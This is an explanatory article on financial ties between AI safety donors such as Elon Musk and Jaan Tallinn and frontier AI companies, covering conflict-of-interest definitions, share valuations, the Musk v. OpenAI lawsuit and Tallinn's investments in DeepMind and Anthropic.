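# Financial ties between AI safety donors and frontier AI companies

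## What the ties are and when they amount to a conflict of interest

AI safety work aims to find and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from deliberate misuse to the loss of human control. Companies do some of this work on their own models. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers do much of the rest, and for years a few very rich donors have supplied most of their funding. Several of these donors have also founded, financed or owned shares in frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models.

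Four companies matter most here. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, has belonged to Google since 2014 and makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the Grok models and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

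Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, is both an AI safety donor and an investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, approached him for money in early 2021, and his stake in the company has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes safety grades for the large AI companies, and supports other organisations that work on catastrophic risks, according to SCAI's conference profile *Jaan Tallinn*. He has funded groups that test, grade or criticise Anthropic. If one of them published a finding that led a government to restrict Claude, Tallinn would probably lose money.

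His public statements, though, go against his financial interest as a shareholder. In December 2026 he told the BBC that AI is now helping to build more AI and that "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A halt to training would presumably hurt a company whose price depends on the expectation of better models, so anyone who knew only about his shares would have guessed wrong about what he would say. How the people he funds behave is a separate question and harder to observe.

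### Conflict and bias

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, defined it in 1993 as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his definition in full. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant, in which the circumstances need only create a risk of undue influence. Steinbrook, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* reproduce the Institute's version.

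That definition has three parts. The primary interest is whatever the person's role obliges them to serve. A researcher who tests a company's model is obliged to produce an accurate result, and a grantmaker's employee is obliged to pick the grants that do most for the charity's purpose. The secondary interest is usually legitimate in itself. Money is the standard example, but the Institute's list, as Columbia University gives it, also includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. Rules focus on money mainly because outsiders can measure it.

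Every donor influences research by choosing what to fund, and few people object when someone who fears engineered pandemics funds work on pandemics. The influence becomes "undue" when a grantee softens a finding about a company, or drops a line of inquiry, because of what the donor owns.

A conflict of interest can therefore exist without bias. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties to a lawsuit has a conflict before the hearing begins, and still has one if the ruling is faultless. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that conflicts can undermine trust in research and institutions even when there is no evidence that the work has suffered.

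When a donor holds shares, it is less obvious who has the conflict. The legal concept of a conflict of interest comes from fiduciary law, which governs people who must act for someone else's benefit. On that stricter view, a donor giving away their own money may have no conflict, since they owe the recipients no duty, but the directors of a foundation do owe a duty to its charitable purpose. A researcher at a nonprofit that receives grants typically owns no Anthropic shares but wants the next grant. This creates a conflict about Anthropic only if the donor cares how Anthropic fares, or if the researcher thinks the donor does.

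### Shares, valuations and charities

Equity is ownership of part of a company, in the form of shares. Suppose that a young company has 90 shares and sells a donor 10 new ones for $1 million each. The donor now owns 10 per cent of the company, and the share price implies a valuation, or total worth, of $100 million. Two years later the company sells 25 new shares to other investors at $4 million each, which implies a valuation of $500 million. There are now 125 shares, so the donor's part has shrunk to 8 per cent, which investors call dilution. The donor is not poorer, because the ten shares have risen in value from $10 million to $40 million.

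The donor then gives five of the shares to charity. The recipient could be a private foundation, which is a charity that a single person or family usually funds and controls, or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a larger charity. With a donor-advised fund, the donor irrevocably gives up the shares and later recommends grants, which the charity nearly always approves. If the share price doubles to $8 million, the donor's remaining five shares go from $20 million to $40 million, and so do the charity's five. The donor can spend only their own gain on a house, while the charity's gain pays for more grants. If the charity had sold its shares on the day it received them, the doubling would have added nothing to its budget.

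A private company's valuation usually comes from the last sale of shares, which may be months old. A stock market listing replaces it with a price that changes throughout the trading day. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) was published in late October. By 20 November, the day after trading began, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put each founder's worth at about $20 billion.

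Even with a public share price, people disagree about how many shares to count when valuing Anthropic. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) equates the first day's closing price of $97.17 a share with a valuation of $1.27 trillion. The shares closed lower the next day, at $88.91, yet *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) values the company at $1.6 trillion at the end of the week. The likeliest reason is that the larger figure includes shares that staff may receive later. Cameron reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and more than 1.1 billion other awards. When employees use options, the company issues new shares, which dilutes other shareholders' stakes.

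### Six kinds of tie

The ties between safety donors and AI companies differ most in who is better off when the company's value rises.

With **personal shares**, the donor keeps any gain and can spend it on anything. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is an example. In an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he explained his investments in AI companies by saying "I want to displace money that doesn't care". That may well be his motive, but it doesn't change how much he gains from the shares. An investor can also have billions at stake without any say in how the company behaves. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one class of Anthropic's shares has a full claim on profits and no vote on general matters, while a single founders' share has 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits.

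**Shares held by a foundation** add to its grant budget, not to the donor's spending money, so any eventual gain goes to grantees. Donors often present transferring shares to a foundation as a way to remove a conflict of interest, and it does remove the one in their private finances. But it also gives nonprofits that depend on the foundation a financial stake in the company's success. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give through a foundation, Good Ventures, and are the main funders of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Companies can also create such ties. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large part of OpenAI, and Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026).

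**A grant to a company** buys no equity. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and the grant itself gave the funder no claim on future profits. But it did give the funder a reputational stake, because the decision to back a laboratory looks wise if the laboratory turns out well and foolish if it turns out to be dangerous.

**A board seat** may give a director no financial interest in the company, unless the company pays its directors in shares or the director represents an investor. Tallinn was once an "investor director" of DeepMind, as SCAI notes, so he held both a seat and shares there. A director owes a legal duty to the company, which can conflict with their duty to a charity. An observer attends board meetings without a vote and normally without that duty. Directors and observers both learn confidential information that they cannot share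 with the groups they fund.

**Family and staff links** extend the financial gain to a person's household or future employer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and also works at the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes this and other connections, and discloses that Transformer's own primary funder is Coefficient Giving, so the money also reaches an outlet that reports on these ties. A grants officer who hopes for a job at an AI company has a similar but weaker interest, which would not appear in a register of shareholdings.

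The newest kind is **gifts from a company's own founders and employees**. A higher share price benefits both donor and recipient, because it raises the donor's wealth and the size of the possible gift. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Early in 2026, with the company valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion. After the listing, the founders' holdings came to roughly $142 billion, which makes the same pledges worth about $114 billion. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $240 million to each founder's wealth, of which some $190 million goes to charity if the founder keeps the pledge. Many early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out which ways of giving do the most good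 and treats AI risk as a leading cause. Some of the money could therefore reach groups that review Anthropic's own safety claims, a possibility Karnofsky has acknowledged in writing.

One decision can create several ties at once. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, for example, came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

### The main cases

| Donor | Company | Year | Sum | Position at the end of 2026 |
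|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | from 2015 | $38m–$45m in gifts (accounts differ) | No shares; controls a rival |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 2023 | Founder's shares | Controls it through SpaceX |
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | before 2014 | Not public | None; Google owns DeepMind |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | 2021 | Led a $124m round | Shareholder |
| Open Philanthropy (Moskovitz and Tuna) | OpenAI | 2017 | $30m grant | No shares; board seat ended in 2021 |
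| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic | 2021 | Not public | Stake moved to a nonprofit vehicle |
| Sam Bankman-Fried (FTX) | Anthropic | 2022 | $500m | None; bankruptcy estate sold the stake |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Anthropic | 2021 | Founders' shares | About $20bn each; 80% pledged |
| Anthropic's staff | Anthropic | from 2021 | Options and shares as pay | Close to $250bn at the offer price |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | 2025 | About 26% at the restructuring | Large shareholder |

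### What evidence could bear on the question

Company filings, grant databases and donors' own statements can establish who owned what, and when. They show that a donor had a reason and an opportunity to influence grantees, which is enough for a conflict of interest but far from proof of bias.

Some arguments try to close that gap by describing how influence could spread, including without anyone giving instructions. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if Anthropic's employees share an information environment, a social circle, advisers and a financial interest, their separate choices could favour the same sorts of nonprofit. The essay also raises the objection that thousands of employees hold diverse views, and that staff of drug companies give to critics of the industry. It replies that the employees need only agree enough to shift the total.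 Whether they agree that much is an empirical question that the argument alone cannot settle.

Medicine and other fields have large numbers of sponsored and unsponsored studies to compare, and AI safety is too small a field to have as many. It is unclear how well the results from those fields carry over to AI safety. A drug company generally pays for trials of its own product and wants a particular answer, whereas a safety donor may own one or two per cent of a company, pay for work on the whole industry, and sincerely want to hear bad news.

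Comparing what grantees publish about different companies is more informative. If groups with Anthropic-linked donors rate Anthropic above xAI, the reason could be bias, or it could be that Anthropic has better safeguards. To distinguish between these explanations, it would help to see how groups without such donors rate the same companies by the same criteria, or how one group's ratings changed after its donor invested in Anthropic.

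Publications leave out groups that never got a grant. Records of grant decisions can reveal a pattern in who misses out, and insiders can describe pressure that was never written down. Insiders' accounts need care, because people who lost funding have a reason to blame the donor's shares and people who still have funding have a reason to keep quiet. A case study of one evaluator, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk assessments, can show how independence works in practice, including who pays, who grants access to the models and who can hold back a report, but it can't show how typical that evaluator is.

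Attempts to remedy a conflict of interest can serve as rough experiments. If grantees became noticeably harsher towards a company after their donor sold its shares in it, the shares had probably influenced them. If nothing changed, the shares may never have influenced them, or friendships and a shared outlook may have been influencing them all along.

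## Elon Musk: donor, OpenAI co-founder and owner of a rival

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, but he fell out with the people who run it and now controls a competitor, xAI. The usual worry about a safety donor who owns shares in an AI company is that the groups he funds will go easy on that company. Musk's business also benefits from damaging reports about OpenAI. If his money biases what safety groups publish, their work will probably be too harsh on OpenAI and too lenient on xAI.

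### DeepMind and the first safety grants

Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography puts the amount at about $5 million. In a 2014 CNBC interview, Musk said he was not looking for a return but wanted to keep an eye on AI developers, because he thought the results could be dangerous. This resembles Tallinn's wish to displace less caring investors, and outsiders can't check either man's motive. A small shareholder also has little power to act on what he sees. Musk's stake ended when Google took over. He then funded safety research and later helped start a laboratory to compete with Google.

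In January 2015 Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was less than a year old. FLI held an open competition and in July chose 37 research teams, from nearly 300 applications, to share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of the others were much smaller and went to academics for work such as getting software to learn what people want or proving that it will behave as specified. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the programme. In 2018 FLI ran a second round of about $2 million with money left over from Musk's gift.

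Very little money had gone to this kind of research before, and the gift helped make it a respectable subject for computer scientists. The gift also involved the least conflict of interest of anything in Musk's record. He no longer owned any of DeepMind, OpenAI did not exist yet, and his car company, Tesla, was developing driver-assistance software, which has a fairly weak connection to research on long-term AI safety.

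### What Musk promised OpenAI and what he gave

OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015 with $1 billion in commitments from backers including Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. In 2024 OpenAI published emails in which Musk had urged his co-founders to announce $1 billion instead of the $100 million they had planned to raise, and had offered to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit ended up with roughly $135 million in donations, about 13 per cent of the announced $1 billion, and less than $45 million of that came from Musk.

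Musk's own figure for his gifts to OpenAI has fallen over time. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had given about $100 million. Two months later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. His lawyers put the total at $44 million in a November 2024 court filing, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives the sum at the 2026 trial as $38 million. Tax filings don't settle the total, because some of the money passed through other charities. TechCrunch searched the public filings in 2023 and could trace only about $15 million to Musk with certainty. Part of the remaining gap may depend on whether the total includes rent. Musk testified that he stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in 2017 but kept paying for OpenAI's office until 2020, according to the legal commentary *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*.

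Musk's donations to OpenAI stopped during an argument about who would control it. In 2017 the co-founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to keep up with Google, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In early 2018 he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla instead. The others refused both proposals, and he left the board that February.

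OpenAI's announcement said Musk was leaving the board to avoid a possible future conflict of interest, because Tesla was doing more AI work. The concern was reasonable. In June 2017, while Musk was on OpenAI's board and was its largest individual donor, he had hired Andrej Karpathy, one of its best-known researchers, to run Tesla's AI team. But later reporting and OpenAI's published emails suggest that the fight over control of OpenAI mattered more to his departure than the conflict of interest did.

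### xAI and the pause letter

On 9 March 2023 Musk incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada. On 22 March FLI published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk was the most famous person to sign. He did not announce xAI until July.

The thirteen days between xAI's incorporation and the open letter look bad, and the letter's wording makes them look worse, because only a laboratory ready to train a model stronger than GPT-4 would have had to stop. xAI had no model at the time. It released its first, Grok-1, in November 2023, nearly eight months after the letter, and Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A six-month pause would therefore have held back OpenAI but not xAI, and would have given xAI time to hire staff and buy chips.

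That potential gain does not show why Musk signed. He had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, when he had no AI company to protect. Thousands of other people signed the letter, including leading academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who did not own a rival to OpenAI. Musk later said he had expected the appeal to be futile and wanted to be on record in favour of a pause. If so, he is unlikely to have been counting on a pause to help his business. It would still have been better for FLI and the other signatories if he had disclosed the new company when he signed, since critics of the letter soon used xAI to dismiss the whole appeal.

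xAI has since become a small part of a much larger business. It merged in March 2025 with X, formerly Twitter, which Musk also controlled, and SpaceX completed its merger with xAI in February 2026, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz. His breakdown of SpaceX's stock-market filing puts the revenue of its AI segment, which includes advertising and subscriptions on X, at $3.2 billion in 2025. The segment's operating loss was about twice that, and it accounted for $12.7 billion of capital spending, more than the rocket and satellite businesses put together. Musk holds 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes through a special class of shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He therefore decides what xAI does, which Tallinn, with a minority holding in Anthropic, cannot do there.

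### The computing deal with Anthropic

In May 2026 Musk also acquired a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, through a rental deal rather than shares. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. xAI would keep training its own models at a second site. Anthropic needed the capacity because demand for Claude had grown far faster than it had planned for, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

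According to SpaceX's filing two weeks later, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both sites, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. SpaceX's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.69 billion. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, enough to increase that revenue by about 80%.

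The owner of one frontier AI company is now a major supplier to another. If a regulator forced Anthropic to scale back Claude, xAI might pick up some customers, but SpaceX could lose Anthropic as a tenant. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, because the rent is a definite sum but nobody knows how many Claude users would switch to Grok. Anthropic also has reasons to be careful, because three months is a short time to replace that much computing power.

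Musk had been hostile to Anthropic, but his public view of the company changed along with the business relationship. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with its senior staff, asking how they make sure that Claude is good for humanity, and "was impressed", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026). His endorsement is very weak evidence about Anthropic's safety because of what he was about to earn, though the meetings may have changed his mind and led to the contract. The trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was also in its second week at the time.

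### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case and filed a broader one in federal court on 5 August 2024, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president. He alleged that they had taken money for a charity and used it to build a business for themselves and for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

A donor who makes an outright gift to an American charity usually cannot sue over how the charity spends it. State attorneys general have that job, and California's declined to join Musk's suit. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning he gave the money for a specific purpose and on terms that OpenAI accepted. He said the terms were that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but strong enough to go to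 trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the gifts had no strings attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google.

OpenAI also filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025. Its lawyers accused him of trying to wreck the company and build a competitor that would take the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk", as quoted by The Hill. Their main example was a $97.4 billion offer that a Musk-led group of investors had made for the nonprofit's assets that February. OpenAI called the offer a sham meant to disrupt its restructuring. Musk asked the judge to dismiss or delay these claims, and she refused in August 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025).

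Shortly before the trial, Musk changed his case in ways that made it look less self-interested. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him, and he dropped his fraud claims, which left only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment from the original 26 claims, Fortune (2026) reported. He still wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit conversion that OpenAI had completed in October 2025, and award damages of up to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Giving up the damages left him with the larger of his two interests, his ownership of xAI, which would have benefited greatly from a court order that stripped OpenAI of its leaders and its means of raising money.

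The three-week trial in Oakland began at the end of April 2026. Under cross-examination, Musk acknowledged that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own company. The judge excluded testimony about whether AI might destroy humanity, so the jury never considered Musk's stated reason for caring about OpenAI's structure.

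On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim, so the jury had to decide whether he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the donations he had stopped in 2017 and to his 2020 remark that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

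The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Fortune, 2026). It also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which holds that a person who has behaved badly in a matter cannot ask a court for help with it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that defence rested on Musk's efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. A ruling on it would have come closest to a judicial finding on whether his commercial interest had tainted his complaint as a donor.

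Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the verdict set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also still has antitrust claims from the same lawsuit about OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, which the judge had set aside for a possible second phase. In July she issued an order that could let those claims go forward, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Swift and Wilts doubt that the claims will get far. The judge had already remarked after the verdict that there is "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

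His companies have sued OpenAI separately. A judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In Texas, an antitrust case over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices continues against OpenAI after Apple settled (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Neither case concerns charity or safety, and both make it easier to believe OpenAI's description of the main lawsuit as another move by a competitor.

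Even so, people who didn't own a competitor made much the same argument. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in April 2025 saying the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, filed a brief supporting some of Musk's points. Musk's motives are a good reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't affect whether OpenAI's founders made a promise to donors in 2015 and broke it.

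### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI's lawyers were suspicious of others besides Musk. In the second half of 2025, they sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed the company's restructuring. A party to a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents or testimony from people who are not part of the case. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received one. They included Encode, a one-man watchdog called The Midas Project, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had campaigned against the restructuring in California.

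Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI #15*) and for documents about Meta, another AI competitor. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and that has since become law.

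Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, learned of his subpoena on 19 August, when his roommate messaged him that a man was at the door with legal papers (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston's group had published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on the company's history. The subpoena was nearly identical to Encode's, and by his account OpenAI wanted his communications with journalists, lawmakers and others, The Decoder reported.

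Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the requests as ordinary fact-finding. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder reported earlier that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had accused the critics of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

Encode replied that it had no documents of the kind OpenAI wanted about Musk and Meta because there was no such relationship, Gizmodo reported. Johnston said that Musk did not fund him and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had simply asked. OpenAI has not published any evidence that Musk funded either group's work. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

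The question about funding was fair, because legislators and the public would have wanted to know if a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. A plain denial does not rule out money that arrived through an intermediary, but a list of donors would have answered the question. Communications with reporters and lawmakers reveal much more about the critics' plans than about who funded them. A one-man nonprofit also lacks the time and lawyers to collect these records, unlike a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

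Because Musk is both a former safety donor and OpenAI's rival, OpenAI could treat any critic as a possible front for him, including critics he had never funded. This probably reduces scrutiny of OpenAI, since small groups now have to consider legal costs before they criticise it or file a brief in a case that involves him.

### How Musk's interest differs from other donors'

A shareholder in Anthropic who funds safety groups may hope that they treat Anthropic kindly. Musk has a similar interest in xAI and, since May 2026, a weaker one in Anthropic. He would like critics of OpenAI to be as harsh as possible. A rule that applies to every laboratory has mixed effects for him, because it slows both his rivals and his own company. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest AI developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would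 probably have covered xAI. His support is some evidence that his concern about AI is not just a way to attack OpenAI, though a developer that is behind may also lose less from regulation than the leader.

Readers can discount Musk's own remarks about OpenAI fairly easily because his feud with the company is well known. Reports by groups he funds are harder to judge. Their criticism of OpenAI may be right, since the company has given critics real grounds for complaint. Silence about xAI would therefore be a better sign of his influence than criticism of OpenAI.

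This can be tested on only a few groups, because most of Musk's known safety money went to FLI and OpenAI, and he has not built a regular programme of safety grants as Tallinn and Moskovitz have. His largest recent promise to the public has no safety purpose. In October 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, he said he would give one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, about $10 billion in all. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai regards both the share giveaway and Anthropic's fund as reputation management by companies that expect to become unpopular.

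FLI is therefore the only large case, and an imperfect one. When the pause letter came out, Reuters described FLI as primarily funded by the Musk Foundation, based on an entry in a European Union register. But in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given FLI cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million, many times Musk's known donations to it. FLI has since given xAI poor safety grades. It would be unlikely to do that if it were protecting Musk's company, but Buterin's gift also left it with little reason to fear losing Musk's funding.

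## Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn owns Anthropic shares and funds groups that examine the company, which is the situation critics of safety donors usually have in mind. His grant programme publishes its results, so there is much more evidence about how he uses his money than about how Musk uses his.

### Why he invested in companies he feared

In March 2009 Tallinn met Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that an AI much cleverer than people would probably destroy them. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had been a sceptic until that meeting. By 2011 he put the chance of human extinction from an AI catastrophe in double digits, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026).

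Tallinn began giving money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and helped to found a research centre on catastrophic risks at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He also invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He says he invests to displace investors who don't care about safety. This reasoning holds only if a startup would have raised the same amount without him. If it would have raised less, his money speeds up the technology.

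### DeepMind and its ethics board

DeepMind found its first big backer through MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met the investor Peter Thiel around the institute's 2010 conference, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested soon afterwards. Tallinn was also an early backer and joined DeepMind's board. Other early backers were Musk, who took a small stake, and Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

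Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders asked for two unusual terms, a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never disclosed who was on the board. Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX's headquarters in August 2015, and it apparently never met again. That December, Musk and his co-founders announced OpenAI.

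DeepMind's leaders kept seeking some independence from Google. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described a confidential agreement that would give an ethics board control over any human-level AI that DeepMind built. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that after years of talks, Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped its published promise not to build AI for weapons.

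Tallinn's influence as an investor ended after about three years, when a much larger company bought him out. The safeguards meant to replace investors like him depended on the buyer's goodwill. This is a serious problem for the idea of steering AI companies by owning shares in them, because successful startups nearly always are acquired by a bigger company or go public.

### Anthropic's first investors

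Tallinn met Dario Amodei through MIRI, years before Anthropic was founded. While Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met regularly with him and his colleagues and offered to fund OpenAI's safety research, but ultimately gave OpenAI nothing. Accounts differ on who first contacted whom about Anthropic. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI, while Forbes.kz reports that Amodei approached Tallinn when looking for investors.

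On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn was the lead investor. The announcement also named Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as participants, but did not give the size of each investment.

At least four of these five investors have also funded AI safety work. Schmidt's foundation started a $10 million programme of safety research in 2025. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 and now called Macroscopic Ventures, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give about $100 million in 2026. Because it holds shares in Anthropic, its grantees have an indirect stake in the company's success.

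Because so many of the investors were worried about AI, it is hard to tell whose money Tallinn's investment displaced, and some of it may have come from people who agreed with him. He had doubts at the time. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed up the others. Less cautious investors came in later anyway. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November 2026, about 650 times as much as in the Series A.

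### Whether he sat on Anthropic's board

Online profiles disagree about whether Tallinn has been a director of Anthropic, an observer on its board or neither. The best evidence is his 2023 interview with Semafor, according to which he chose not to take a board seat. He wanted somebody he trusted to have one, and told Semafor he had been looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser joined the board.

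It is less certain whether Tallinn attended meetings as an observer. The profiles that say he did could be right, because a private company does not have to disclose its observers.

Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, joined at the same time. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* stresses his experience of building large technology companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, picked Kreps, so the change didn't simply give a safety seat to investors. But Tallinn's preferred director had left within about three years, roughly as long as Tallinn's own time at DeepMind.

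### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

Tallinn does most of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. SFF organises rounds in which outside advisers, called recommenders, decide how to divide a donor's money, and it has no large endowment of its own. Tallinn was the largest of several funders in 2023, according to SFF's results for that year. By 2024 he was the only one, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

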